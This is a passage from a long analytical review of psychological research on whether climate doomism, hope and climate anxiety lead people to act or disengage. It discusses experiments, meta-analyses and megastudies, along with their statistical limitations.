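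Researchers can adjust for trust only as well as they can measure it, and those who studied the 48 countries acknowledge that it has been hard to define simply. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because long-serving activists see many campaigns fail and some, like those de Moor studied, become pessimists but carry on. A survey that includes many such people may understate any harm that fatalism does to everyone else.

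### What happens when people read that it is too late

The closest thing to a direct test is a set of three experiments from 2020 that randomly assigned people to climate messages with different endings. In the first, 200 Americans read a text with an optimistic or pessimistic ending. In the second, 449 people watched a video in which only the last six seconds differed, then read one of the two written endings. The pessimistic endings still said that people could turn things around.

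People who received the pessimistic ending found the message more emotionally intense and rated climate change as a greater risk. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average risk rating was 5.66 after the pessimistic text and 5.20 after the optimistic one, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The averages were 5.56 after the pessimistic video and 5.17 after the optimistic one, a difference that met the threshold.

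The third experiment, with 1,115 people from a nationally representative panel, added a fatalistic ending, which said it was too late to turn things around. Participants then rated the statement "I believe my actions have an influence on climate change" from 1 to 4. The average was 2.91, and the three groups did not differ significantly. With about 370 people per group, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2, so a moderate or large effect on personal efficacy is unlikely.

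The researchers nevertheless concluded that pessimistic endings strengthen people's belief that their own behaviour matters, even when the message is fatalistic. They reasoned that pessimistic endings made people more emotional, and that more emotional people held this belief more strongly. But they had randomly assigned the endings, not the emotions. People who already feel responsible for the climate probably find any message about it more moving, which would produce the same pattern. The direct comparison of the endings is more reliable, and it shows no effect in either direction.

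The study doesn't show that doomism is harmless either. People rated the fatalistic ending as only slightly less positive than the pessimistic one (2.98 against 3.36), while the optimistic ending scored 4.52. Many readers may therefore not have taken in the message that it was too late. The researchers also didn't measure whether people acted, and a few lines at the end of one article are a weak stand-in for months of reading doomist posts.

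A far larger experiment tested a frightening message against real effort. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a megastudy with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They assigned each person to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature, which works out at about 5,000 people per group. They then measured four things:

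1. Belief in climate change.
2. Support for climate policies.
3. Willingness to share a fact about food and emissions on social media.
4. Effort on a dull task, in which people searched for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they finished, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

One of the interventions was a message in the "doom and gloom" style. Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024) prints part of it, which tells readers that if they worry mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas they are "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The passage closely follows the opening of David Wallace-Wells's "The Uninhabitable Earth", the essay Mann attacked in 2017, so the message was a fair test of the kind of writing Mann objects to.

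The message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. It also appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. It reduced support for climate policy among people who were sceptical or only moderately convinced about climate change.

Members of the team write in the Resilience post that critics are right to worry that doom and gloom can demoralise the public into inaction. The paper is more cautious, with good reason. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and people who have already spent several minutes on a survey may have less patience for a dull task at the end. Tree planting also fell after two interventions that were not messages of doom, an appeal to work together and writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future. Yet the letter raised support for policy more than any other intervention.

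When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, five others increased tree planting, while some of the negative effects remained. One of several explanations they offer is that messages stressing the consequences of climate change may make planting a tree seem futile. None of their four outcomes measured whether people thought it was too late, and the message does not say that it is. It describes how bad things could get, so the experiment tests fear rather than doomism.

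Intuition is a poor substitute for such tests. In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict how the interventions would affect Americans in the experiment. The scientists were better at predicting changes in belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the results for tree planting. The researchers also compared the predictions with simple rules such as "nothing will have an effect".

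Other experiments give little reason to think that alarming information has much influence in either direction. In *The limits of alarm*, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2025) showed people in two Spanish surveys different scenarios of the future climate. The scenarios made no significant difference to support for publicly funded climate measures or to how much people were willing to pay. In two other experiments, with 413 and 440 participants, some people imagined a dystopian future society. In the second, those people felt more fear, and fear was associated with more collective climate action. This is the opposite of paralysis, but the finding depends on the same uncertain reasoning about emotions as the study of endings.

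A newer experiment comes closer to Mann's question. Commentators often say that people fail to act on climate change because evolution left them unable to respond to distant, abstract threats. *Wired to fail* (2026) describes a plan to test whether that explanation makes people give up. In spring 2026 the researchers were randomly assigning participants to read a text giving this explanation, a text about successful climate campaigns, or an unrelated text. The study's outcomes are climate fatalism, collective efficacy, support for policy and what people intend to do. The abstract, for an August 2026 conference talk, reports no results.

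Measuring fatalism as well as intentions is a clear improvement, because it would show whether the text changed the belief. But "people are built to ignore this" is a different idea from "it is too late". If a text presenting the first idea reduces engagement, that will suggest that some fatalistic stories do harm, but leave open whether claims that it is physically too late do.

### What is unproven, and how to test it

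The evidence supports part of Mann's psychological claim. People who think climate change is unstoppable tend to report doing less, across many countries, and a frightening message can be shared widely without leading people to make any effort. But it remains unproven that adopting the belief makes people less active than they were. The evidence also does not support extending the charge from doomists to people who are only pessimistic about governments, as Mann does when he criticises "soft doomism".

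To test the unproven claim that believing it is too late stops people from acting, researchers could try to persuade people of that belief, but they would have to mislead them about the science. Surveying the same people every year would be more honest and would show whether the belief or the inaction came first, but it would not rule out a third cause, such as a lost job, that led to both.

A better test would correct the belief. Researchers could find people who think it is too late to do anything and randomly assign half to read an accurate account of why warming should roughly stop at net zero and why any warming avoided reduces harm. The other half would read an unrelated text of the same length, so that a difference in time spent could not explain the outcome, as it may have in the tree-planting result. The researchers would check right after the reading whether the belief had changed,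 and some weeks later they would count donations or letters to representatives, preferably from records rather than participants' own reports.

If 10% of the control group and 13% of the people given the correction wrote to a representative, the study would need about 1,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Between 9% and 16% of Americans say it is too late, depending on the wording, so researchers would have to question between about 22,000 and 39,000 people to find enough who say so. That would be expensive, but the 63-country experiment had more participants. If the correction changed people's minds and they still did no more than the control group, Mann would be wrong about why doomists don't act.

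## Does hope make people act?

On average, people who feel hopeful about climate change do slightly more about it than people who don't. The gap is much wider when the hope is about something they can do themselves, and it reverses when they are hopeful because they think the problem is not serious. Messages written to raise hope have had very little effect on what people do. Believing that action works probably matters more than feeling hopeful, though no study has fully separated the two.

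The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *Hopium or empowering hope?* by Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023). They screened 1,729 articles and kept 38, which reported 46 studies. In 22, researchers only surveyed people about their hope and climate engagement. In the other 24, they tried to raise hope, usually with a short message, and then measured engagement.

### What people are hopeful about

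Thirty-nine of the studies measured how hopeful people were. Hope and engagement correlated at r = 0.18 on average, which means that about 56% of people with above-average hope are also more engaged than average. But the prediction interval runs from −0.36 to 0.63, partly because people were hopeful about different things:

| What the hope was about | Studies | Average correlation with engagement |
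|---|---|---|
| Actions people could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |
| A message they had just read or watched | 9 | 0.26 |
| Goals or solutions, including scientific and political ones | 13 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| Climate change not being serious, or solving itself | 5 | −0.40 |

Action hope, in the first row, has a correlation of 0.40 with engagement, so about 63% of people with above-average action hope are more engaged than average. Among people with above-average denial-based hope, in the last row, the share is about 37%. Questions about climate change in general may have one of the weakest links with engagement because they measure both kinds of hope.

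Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, has long distinguished hope based on denial from "constructive hope", which rests on trust in what people can do. In 2012 she reported that people whose hope came from thinking action was unnecessary were less likely to act. That is almost bound to be true, and it doesn't show that hope made them passive, because someone who thinks warming is harmless has no reason to campaign against it, whether or not they feel hopeful.

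The link with action hope is hard to interpret because all 22 surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show whether hope or action came first. Suppose a woman joins a campaign against a gas power station and the council rejects the station. A survey a month later would find her both hopeful and active, but her hope came from the campaign. Geiger and colleagues looked for signs that engagement produces hope and found weak evidence against it, but they say this needs a proper test.

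Hope's correlation with engagement did not differ significantly between private behaviour, campaigning and support for climate policy. The correlation was also similar whether researchers recorded what people did or asked what they intended to do, although only five studies recorded actual behaviour.

### What hopeful messages achieve

The experimental evidence is less encouraging. The 24 experiments tested 33 ways of raising hope, and the average effect on engagement was d = 0.08. If you picked one person at random who received a hopeful message and another who didn't, the first would be more engaged about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing. The lower end of the confidence interval is 0.002, and the prediction interval runs from −0.31 to 0.48. An experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect.

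The type of message mattered:

- Twelve told people that society could deal with climate change, for example by describing new policies, solar panels or climate marches. This is what most people would call a hopeful message, and its effect was close to nothing (d = 0.05).
- Two told people that they personally could make a difference, for example because a government agency takes citizens' comments into account. The effect was larger (d = 0.18) but not quite statistically significant.
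- Six stressed how important it is to address climate change (d = 0.12, also not quite significant).
- Three described how conditions could stay as they are if people acted. These seemed to reduce engagement slightly (d = −0.19). But the researchers had compared them with messages about the severe harm that would follow if nobody acted, so the warnings may have raised engagement while the hopeful version did nothing.
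- Two were longer experiences, a training programme and a computer simulation. They had by far the largest effect (d = 0.49).

The remaining eight combined several of these approaches and had no significant effect.

The longer experiences look promising, and they are the nearest thing in the meta-analysis to the workshops Joanna Macy designed. But they appear to come from the two studies that had no control group. The researchers compared participants before and after, and people who have just spent hours on climate change may report more engagement because they know someone expects it of them.

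Perhaps short messages do little because they raise hope only slightly. On average they raised it by d = 0.31, a small to medium amount. If the correlation of 0.18 reflected cause and effect, this increase would raise engagement by 0.31 × 0.18, or about 0.06, which is close to the 0.08 that researchers found. On this view hope does increase engagement, and the solution is simply a message that raises hope more.

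Geiger and colleagues tested whether the messages that raised hope most also raised engagement most. They seemed to, but the pattern depended on a single study, in which a programme that helped educators talk about climate change raised both a great deal. Without that study, the relationship became slightly negative and was no longer statistically significant. This is what one would expect if the messages worked through something other than hope, but it doesn't prove that hope is useless, because the messages differed in many other ways.

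Most studies also sampled students or the general public, mainly in wealthy countries, especially the United States, and only one sampled climate activists. Twenty-one of the 24 experiments measured engagement immediately after the message, so they can show whether hope gets people started, but not whether it keeps tired campaigners going.

### When hope soothes

The psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Inga Pauls and Smadar Cohen-Chen argued in 2019 that hope helps people cope with stress in two ways. It can help them solve the problem by making a better future seem worth working for. It can also help them manage their feelings by making the problem less upsetting, but this kind of hope, which critics call "hopium", may make them no more likely to act, or even less likely.

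Suppose two neighbours read that solar power is spreading faster than anyone predicted, and both become more hopeful. One concludes that their town could have it too and writes to the council, while the other is relieved and does nothing further.

In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported something like the second reaction. News of progress in cutting emissions weakened people's motivation to do more, apparently because it made climate change feel less threatening. Campaigners who publicise their successes run this risk, but the effect doesn't seem to be a general rule. The twelve messages about what society can do included news of recent policies, and on average they didn't change engagement much. People who hear that emissions have stopped rising may conclude that others have the problem in hand, whereas the story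 of how six neighbours stopped a power station suggests that effort gets results.

Ojala describes a third use of hope, which she calls meaning-focused coping. It lets people face bad news without turning away, and so keeps them involved over a long time. If she is right, an experiment that measures engagement five minutes after a message will miss most of hope's effect.

In *Against the odds* (2020), the psychologists Simon Bury, Michael Wenzel and Lydia Woodyatt treat hope as a source of support for climate action even when success looks unlikely. That fits Macy's claim that people can act without expecting to win. But Geiger's team did not sort studies by how likely participants thought success was, so the correlation of 0.40 for action hope may come mostly from people who think their side has a good chance.

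### Three large experiments

Since the meta-analysis, researchers have tested far more messages on far more people. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, asked behavioural scientists for ideas and tested 17 of them on 31,324 Americans. Each took about five minutes. A control group watched a video about tying knots. Afterwards, everyone had the chance to take or promise various actions, which the researchers combined into separate scores:

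- Public awareness: signing up for newsletters, sharing a video, and promising to discuss climate change or join a march.
- Political advocacy: signing a petition, writing to a representative and supporting climate-friendly politicians.
- Financial advocacy: donating, and promising to leave banks that invest in fossil fuels.
- Lifestyle: promising to eat less beef and fly less.

The strongest message for the first two scores combined collective efficacy with the emotional rewards of taking part. People were asked whether sharing a video, writing to a politician, donating and marching could help. Those who doubted that sharing or donating would help read that they were wrong. According to the text, the Sunrise Movement, a group of young activists, had helped to advance climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act, a major American spending law. People were then asked to remember or imagine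 making friends through climate action, and read that acting could make them happier.

The table shows how many points out of 100 this message and four others added to each advocacy score, compared with the control group. The figures come from Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *Supplementary Materials for A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*.

| Message | Public awareness | Political | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
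| Collective efficacy and emotional rewards | 9.7 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Keeping America's nature pure and sacred | 7.6 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Threat and injustice, with solutions | 6.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Stories that evoke hope and anger | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Benefits of climate action for jobs and health | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The effect on public awareness is about d = 0.30, nearly four times the average for hopeful messages in the meta-analysis. The purity message did almost as well (the difference was not statistically significant), and it also worked on Republicans, whom most of the other messages hardly moved. The message closest to an ordinary hope appeal, about jobs and health, did no better than the knots. The stories mixed hope (protesters who win a ban on dirty fuel) with anger (a celebrity who condemns plastic bags and flies by private jet), so they can't show the effect of hope alone. A message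 that frightened people and then offered solutions did about as well as the stories.

The ten points may overstate how much people acted. They are points on a scale made largely of promises and people's own reports, and don't mean that ten more people in every hundred did something. The winning message also told people that sharing, writing, donating and marching work, just before the researchers offered them those same actions. Some may have agreed in order to be consistent or polite.

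Dropout rates also differed between groups. When the researchers allowed for the most unfavourable pattern of dropout, the winning message's effect on political advocacy could be anywhere from a 5-point fall to a 12-point rise, although they describe the result as robust.

Goldwert and colleagues separately analysed two things people actually did. An appeal to patriotism got the most people to write to their representatives, and the researchers delivered the letters. In the control group 41% wrote one, and the appeal would raise this to about 47%. The message about purity raised donations most, by about 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 10, though people were giving away the researchers' money rather than their own. The message that increased promises most did not come first for either of these actions, which took real effort or gave up real money.

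Two weeks later the researchers invited everyone back, but only about a quarter replied. They found no significant difference between any message and the control group. This is weak evidence that the effects had vanished, because the smaller sample gave only a 6% to 62% chance of detecting the effects they expected to remain. Their models also appear to adjust for people's scores in the first survey. If a message had raised those scores and the gain had lasted, the adjustment would hide much of it. Nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts two weeks, or whether it lasts long enough to matter to a campaign.

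Goldwert and Vlasceanu also report a follow-up study that took the winning message apart. They randomly assigned 1,986 new participants to one of five groups:

1. The video about knots.
2. The part about efficacy.
3. The part about emotional rewards.
4. Both parts, without the writing exercise.
5. Both parts, with the writing exercise.

The emotional and efficacy parts together, without the writing exercise, raised people's stated likelihood of joining a march by 8.5 points, and neither part alone raised it significantly. People's stated likelihood of leaving banks that fund fossil fuels rose by 4.3 points with the efficacy part alone and 7.7 points with both. The researchers report that the emotional part alone had no significant effect on either outcome or on willingness to share a video, the third outcome they tested. Adding the writing exercise did not increase the effects.

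Each group had only about 400 people, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of either part. Still, efficacy had some effect by itself and a larger one when combined with the pleasure of making friends and feeling useful. People can have that pleasure now, whereas hope is about the future, so the study provides little evidence about whether efficacy needs hope.

Donations are the hardest test of a message. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. The journal had accepted the researchers' plan before they collected the data, so they could not leave out a disappointing result. Six messages shifted several attitudes by between 1 and 4 percentage points, with little difference between parties, but none raised donations. The researchers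 chose the strategies because they were widely cited, not because they were hopeful, so this is evidence about short messages in general. The lack of any effect on donations also casts some doubt on the finding that the purity message raised them, which came from an exploratory analysis that nobody has yet repeated.

The result in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme, Michael Mann and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest to reconcile with the view that people need good news. The researchers tested 17 exercises on 7,624 Americans who already believed in climate change, then asked whether participants intended to do more of twelve things, such as driving less, donating or volunteering. In one set of exercises, people imagined and wrote about either a bad future, in which the world had failed to deal with climate change, or a good one, in which it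 had acted. Some imagined themselves living in that future, and others imagined a fictional character living in it.

Six exercises raised people's intentions to act. Imagining oneself in the bad future raised them most, and it also raised anger, fear and the sense of risk. Writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult came second, and it raised hope and determination but also anger. Imagining the good future, whether for oneself or someone else, was not among the six.

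Mann had earlier cited research that fear tends to make people disengage, but in this study an exercise that frightened people motivated them most. The result doesn't support doomism, because participants imagined a future that people could still prevent. The study also measured only intentions, so it doesn't show that fear changes behaviour. In the 63-country megastudy, the frightening message appeared to reduce tree planting.

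### Does hope do the work, or efficacy?

According to Geiger and colleagues, van Zomeren and his colleagues found that the link between hope and climate engagement disappeared or even reversed once they took into account efficacy, the belief that action works. To see how the link could disappear, suppose, with invented numbers, that hope correlates with efficacy at 0.5 and efficacy correlates with engagement at 0.4. Even if hope itself does nothing, hopeful people will be more engaged because they tend to believe action works. The correlation between hope and engagement will be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, about the same as the 0.18 in the meta-analysis.

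Hope may be a by-product of believing that action works. On this view, a campaigner who learns that letters to the council have worked before becomes more hopeful and more willing to write one, but the hope doesn't cause the writing. The experiments give this some support, since raising hope more did not reliably raise engagement more. In a 2022 experiment by Armbruster and colleagues, the most effective message paired efficacy with a warning about what people stood to lose, but it inspired less hope than a message that paired efficacy with what they stood to gain.

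But adjusting for efficacy can also hide a real effect of hope. If hope leads a man to look for something he can do, and finding it convinces him that action works, then hope has raised his efficacy, and comparing only people with equal efficacy will miss this. Hope and efficacy also overlap. A widely used questionnaire by the psychologist Charles Snyder measures hope as the determination to reach a goal together with ideas about how to get there. Van Zomeren thinks these belong under efficacy. Whether hope is found to move people therefore depends partly on how a researcher defines it. In the meta-analysis, however, results did not differ significantly between studies that measured hope as a feeling and studies that measured it as a way of thinking, which suggests that a better questionnaire alone won't settle the matter.

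Two findings suggest that believing action can work is not enough to make people act. In research on collective action over issues other than climate, Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren found in 2018 that believing a group could succeed predicted action only when people were also hopeful. Someone may agree that protest works in general and still stay at home because she sees no chance of it working this time. In Sinclair's experiment, most exercises, including one that gave facts about how much each action cuts emissions, convinced people that certain actions would help the climate if many people took them. Those facts did not raise intentions to act, and the exercise that raised intentions most did not change this belief.

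These results are easier to reconcile if efficacy has more than one part. A person can know that vegetarian meals would cut emissions if millions of people ate them, yet doubt that millions will or that she can change her own diet. The two exercises in Sinclair's study that most raised people's confidence in their own ability to act, the letter to a child and a list of personal benefits, did raise intentions. The most effective message in Goldwert's study was that other people cared and that campaigns like the one participants could join had already had some success.

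So to recruit people, a campaigner would do better to show them an action that has worked, and the people they would act with, than to reassure them about the future. She doesn't need to hide the danger. It is less clear what she should offer the people already on her committee, who know that action can work but have also seen it fail. If hope has a separate effect, it is probably to keep them involved, as Ojala thinks. To test this, researchers would have to follow activists for months or years and see whether those who lose hope are more likely to leave. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis measured engagement more than once.

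## Does climate anxiety lead to action or to exhaustion?

People who are anxious about climate change tend to do more about it than people who aren't, and they also tend to feel worse. It is much less clear that the anxiety makes them act. Researchers who followed the same people over time mostly found no sign that a rise in someone's anxiety led to more action afterwards. Anger looks more likely to prompt action. Extreme anxiety probably doesn't paralyse many people. Whether it wears activists out is harder to say, because few researchers have studied the question.

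### Two meta-analyses

Clara Kühner's team did the larger of the two meta-analyses, pooling 94 surveys of about 170,000 adults in 27 countries. Dunne reports that 81 of the surveys came out after 2020. Adults with more climate anxiety reported lower wellbeing, but they also reported more energy saving at home, more community activism and more support for climate policy. These links held after the team allowed for general anxiety, so climate anxiety is not just general anxiety. According to idw's *Study*, a press release from the researchers' universities, some links were stronger in the better-quality surveys, and some changed with the questionnaire used.

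Kühner says climate anxiety "may trigger significant action", but correlational studies like these can't show that.

Climate anxiety has a moderate link to poorer wellbeing. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (2024) pooled studies that used the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, the most common questionnaire on the subject, and found a correlation of about −0.30. At that strength, roughly 40% of people with above-average climate anxiety have above-average wellbeing. Part of the correlation comes from the scale itself, which asks whether thinking about climate change makes it hard to concentrate, work or have fun with friends. Someone who says yes is already describing poor wellbeing. In *Anger as a Bridge*, climate anxiety predicted unpleasant feelings even after the researchers allowed for general anxiety, but general anxiety was the stronger predictor.

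*How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) pools 60 correlations from 20 studies to estimate how strongly anxiety is linked to action. It does not cover exhaustion. The last column of the table gives the share of people with above-average anxiety who are also above average in action (50% would mean no link).

| Behaviour or people | Average correlation | Share above average in action |
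|---|---|---|
| All 60 correlations | 0.24 | 58% |
| Public action, such as activism and policy support | 0.36 | 62% |
| Private action, such as recycling | 0.22 | 57% |
| Adults | 0.30 | 60% |
| Adolescents | 0.18 | 56% |

A correlation of 0.24 means that anxiety accounts for about 6% of the variation in action between people (0.24 squared). On continuous scales, this corresponds to about 58 active people in 100 among the more anxious half and 42 in 100 among the less anxious half. A popular shorthand gives 62 and 38, which is correct when anxiety and action are both yes-or-no measures.

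The review's most interesting result is the stronger link with public action, but it is not secure. In studies that adjusted for characteristics such as age or political views, the correlation for private action rose to about 0.29, halving the gap with public action. A survey of young people in 32 countries also points the other way. It linked anxiety to environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 of the countries but to activism in only 12, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Climate anxiety and young people* (2022). Perhaps anxious people turn to activism mainly where protest is safe and they have groups to join. If so, the 2026 review would miss this, because nearly four-fifths of its correlations come from rich countries.

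### What the average says about a single group

The review's prediction interval runs from −0.22 to 0.61. In a new study of the same kind, the share of anxious people who are above average in action could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 71%. If true correlations follow a bell curve, as the review's model assumes, the true correlation would be below zero in roughly one new study in six. An organiser who wants to know whether her most anxious members are also her most active would learn more by asking them than from the review's average.

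About half of the spread lies within single studies, where the correlation for the same people varied with which behaviours or aspects of anxiety the researchers asked about. The review concludes from the interval that anxiety probably leads to paralysis for a "significant minority of individuals or contexts". That goes too far, because the interval describes studies, not individuals. A study can also produce a negative correlation when nobody in it is paralysed, for example if its least anxious participants are calm because they have been campaigning for years.

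Some of the review's citations also need checking. It bases its prediction of a positive correlation on "existing meta-analyses", but neither work it cites is one. *On climate anxiety and the threat it may pose to daily life* (Heeren, Mouguiama-Daouda and Contreras, 2022) reports a single survey of 2,080 French speakers, and *Feeling anxious and being engaged in a warming world* (Becht, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies of adolescents. The review cites the second paper as evidence for a curved relationship, but that paper's results mostly favour a straight line. The review also credits Caroline Hickman's youth survey with findings about teenagers' sense of their future selves, which match the subject of a different paper, *The relationship between climate change anxiety and pro-environmental behavior in adolescents*.

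The total of 34,206 participants looks wrong too. Twenty samples with a median of 476 people and a maximum of 2,080 can't add up to more than about 24,000. The total probably counts people once for each correlation they contributed to.

None of these slips directly changes the pooled figure, because the reviewers calculated it from the studies' own data, but they are a reason to trust its rough size more than its decimals. Small studies that found no link also seem to be missing from the literature, so the true average may be a little lower than 0.24. Two standard corrections for this left the figure almost unchanged, however.

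### Which comes first

Anxiety may lead to action, action may lead to anxiety, or something else, such as caring deeply about nature, may lead to both. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, a British survey, found that concerned people were more likely to be anxious and that anxious people were more likely to act. It suggests that anxiety may therefore be useful. But the results would look the same if concern caused anxiety and action separately.

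Of the 60 correlations in the 2026 review, 53 come from studies that surveyed people only once. Only repeated surveys can show whether climate anxiety or action changes first. *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?* (McLean, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, surveyed 700 Australian and New Zealand adults five times at monthly intervals. McLean published her hypotheses before collecting the data. Hers is the most careful of the repeated surveys, and it found no effect in either direction.

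Her method compares each person with that person's own average, so lasting differences between people, such as their values or upbringing, don't affect the comparison. Suppose a man usually scores 1.5 for anxiety and scores 2 in October. If anxiety drives action, he should do more than usual in November. If action relieves anxiety, he should be calmer in the month after he does more than usual.

People who were more anxious across the whole study were also more active (r = 0.35), as in other surveys. But a month of unusually high anxiety did not predict more action the next month (estimated effect 0.004, confidence interval −0.06 to 0.07). The estimate of action's effect on later anxiety was too imprecise to show whether the effect was positive or negative. The results were the same when McLean looked only at the behaviours that cut emissions most.

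We would expect this pattern if something stable about people, rather than a passing surge of worry, lies behind both anxiety and behaviour. McLean's study is limited, though, because neither changed much from month to month, which left little variation to analyse. A month may also be the wrong interval if fear prompts a donation within the hour or takes a year to lead to a decision.

Other studies have had mixed results. Pavani and colleagues (2023) found that anxiety did predict later action, with an effect of about 0.15. McLean suggests that differences in culture, questionnaire or timing may explain the disagreement. *Eco-anxiety and environmentally friendly consumption in young adults* (2026) describes a survey of 455 young adults in Lithuania, with a second round planned for early 2026. The researchers expect anxiety to predict later behaviour, but the abstract gives no results from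 the second round.

### Does extreme anxiety paralyse people?

The Australian philosopher Glenn Albrecht used the word "eco-paralysis" for a state in which people feel so helpless about the environment that they do nothing. Many psychologists have since proposed that the link between anxiety and action follows an upside-down U, in which anxiety spurs people to act up to a point and then stops them.

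Heeren and colleagues seem to offer the best support for the idea that climate anxiety can inhibit action. They split their participants at the midpoint of the anxiety scale, which put 242 people in the anxious group. Anxiety and action correlated less strongly in that group than in the rest, which they describe as eco-paralysis. Yet the anxious group was more active on average. At most, their result shows that beyond a certain level, more anxiety no longer leads to more action.

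It may not show even that. Splitting people this way leaves a group with similar anxiety scores, and correlations shrink when scores vary less. The spread of anxiety scores was 0.56 in the larger group and 0.31 in the anxious one. If each extra point of anxiety went with the same amount of extra action in both groups, the difference in spread alone would produce correlations of roughly 0.34 and 0.20. Participants also rated their behaviour at 4.07 out of 5 on average, so the most active had little room to score higher. One of the five "behaviours" was feeling guilty about wasting energy, which is an emotion and probably makes the link with anxiety look stronger than it is.

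Becht and colleagues tested the upside-down U on 2,211 adolescents in the Netherlands and Colombia by comparing how well a straight line and a curve fitted the data. In their first study, the curve fitted about 19 times better. In the other two, the straight line mostly fitted better, by a factor of 7 to 13. In *Climate Anxiety and Adolescents' Pro-environment*, a video about the paper, Spitzer says the young people's engagement "did not drop off" as anxiety rose. A German study, *Climate Anxiety*, found no evidence of the upside-down U.

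In McLean's data, slightly more anxiety went with noticeably more action among people with almost no symptoms. Above an anxiety score of 1.43, on a scale that starts at 1, action levelled off almost completely but did not fall.

These studies include few severely anxious people, the group that the theory of paralysis is about. Only two of McLean's 700 participants averaged above the midpoint of the anxiety scale, and 30% reported no symptoms. The adolescents in Becht's studies had low to moderate anxiety. People too distressed to get out of bed are also unlikely to fill in a survey. Severe anxiety may well paralyse some people, but that can't explain why most of the public does so little.

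Anxiety could also hold people back even if its link with action isn't curved. *How Can Climate Change Anxiety Induce Both Pro-Environmental Behaviours and Eco-Paralysis?* reports a survey of 394 people that found two opposing links. Anxious people did more, but they also had less confidence in their ability to cope, and people with less confidence did less. Two equally anxious people might therefore behave differently, depending on whether anxiety has lowered their confidence. Each person answered only once, so low confidence may equally have made some of them anxious.

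Becht and colleagues found that anxiety was more closely linked to activism and other public action among adolescents who thought people could still prevent the worst effects of climate change. The belief did not strengthen the link between anxiety and recycling or other private behaviour. This fits the evidence on hope, where a sense of efficacy also seemed to matter more than the feeling of hope itself.

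### Anger, guilt, grief and despair

Questionnaires about climate anxiety often pick up other emotions, which may have different effects. Stanley and colleagues (2021) asked people about their anger, anxiety and sadness over climate change. All three emotions were associated with collective action, such as joining a protest. After the researchers controlled for the overlap between them, only anger was still associated with action, whether collective or personal. Anxious and sad people reported more depression and stress, but angry people did not.

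In *When eco-anger (but not eco-anxiety nor eco-sadness) makes you change!*, Contreras, Blanchard and colleagues followed 102 Belgian adults for 60 days. Every evening they rated from 0 to 100 how anxious, angry and sad they had felt about climate change that day, whether they had felt motivated to behave in an environmentally friendly way, and whether they had done so. The participants answered on 92% of the evenings.

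Anger was the only one of the three emotions that predicted what people did the next day. Anxiety did not, which is consistent with McLean's monthly data. But anxious days tended to come before angrier ones, so anxiety may contribute to action indirectly, by making people angry. This fits the experiment by Sinclair and colleagues, in which imagining oneself in a bad future raised intentions more than any other exercise and raised both anger and fear.

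The diary study is a reason to take anger seriously, but not to provoke it. The sample was small, nearly three-quarters female and entirely Belgian. Participants rated all their behaviour with a single question, so someone who sorted her rubbish and someone who blocked a road might have given the same answer. Contreras and colleagues had made no prediction about anger beforehand, which makes a chance finding more likely, although the results of Stanley's earlier survey were similar.

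Guilt's effect on action is less clear. *Exploring the relationships between eco-anxiety, eco-guilt, eco-grief, and pro-environmental behavior* (Petkovski, Steinrücke and Dominguez-Rodriguez, 2026) surveyed 311 Dutch and German people. Those who felt more anxiety, guilt or grief about the environment reported doing more to protect it. Guilt formed part of the link between anxiety and action and grief did not, but the reported indirect effect through guilt was negative. Guilt may therefore discourage some people even though guilty people are more active on the whole. Someone who feels guilty about flying might plant a tree or might stop reading about the climate.

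According to the 2026 review, Leite and colleagues (2023) found that people who despaired about climate change were less anxious about it, while hopeful people were more anxious. Worry makes sense only while the outcome is open, and people who despair may think it is already settled. Anxiety was also more strongly associated with action among people who had more hope and less despair. If this pattern holds, a high anxiety score is a poor sign of doomism, since an anxious person may think there is still something to save.

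Most of this evidence comes from Western samples. Kühner's team found 56 studies from Europe, one from Africa and one from South America. In Turkey, anger and grief about climate change are more prominent than anxiety, according to research that Dunne quotes. A questionnaire for anxiety would miss much of what people there feel.

### People who already act

Most survey participants are not activists, and the surveys ask mostly about habits such as turning off lights. Activists may differ in what they feel as well as in what they do. *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry?* (Vecina, Alonso-Ferres and Díaz-Silveira, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,911 Spaniards and compared activists with people who would like to join an environmental group and people who would not. The activists seemed worried but not anxious, in that they thought about the climate a lot without it disrupting their lives.

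Similarly, half of McLean's participants were very or extremely worried about climate change, but hardly any reported the symptoms on the anxiety scale. Worry was also slightly more strongly associated with action than anxiety was (0.38 against 0.35). People can apparently act on climate change without having symptoms of anxiety about it.

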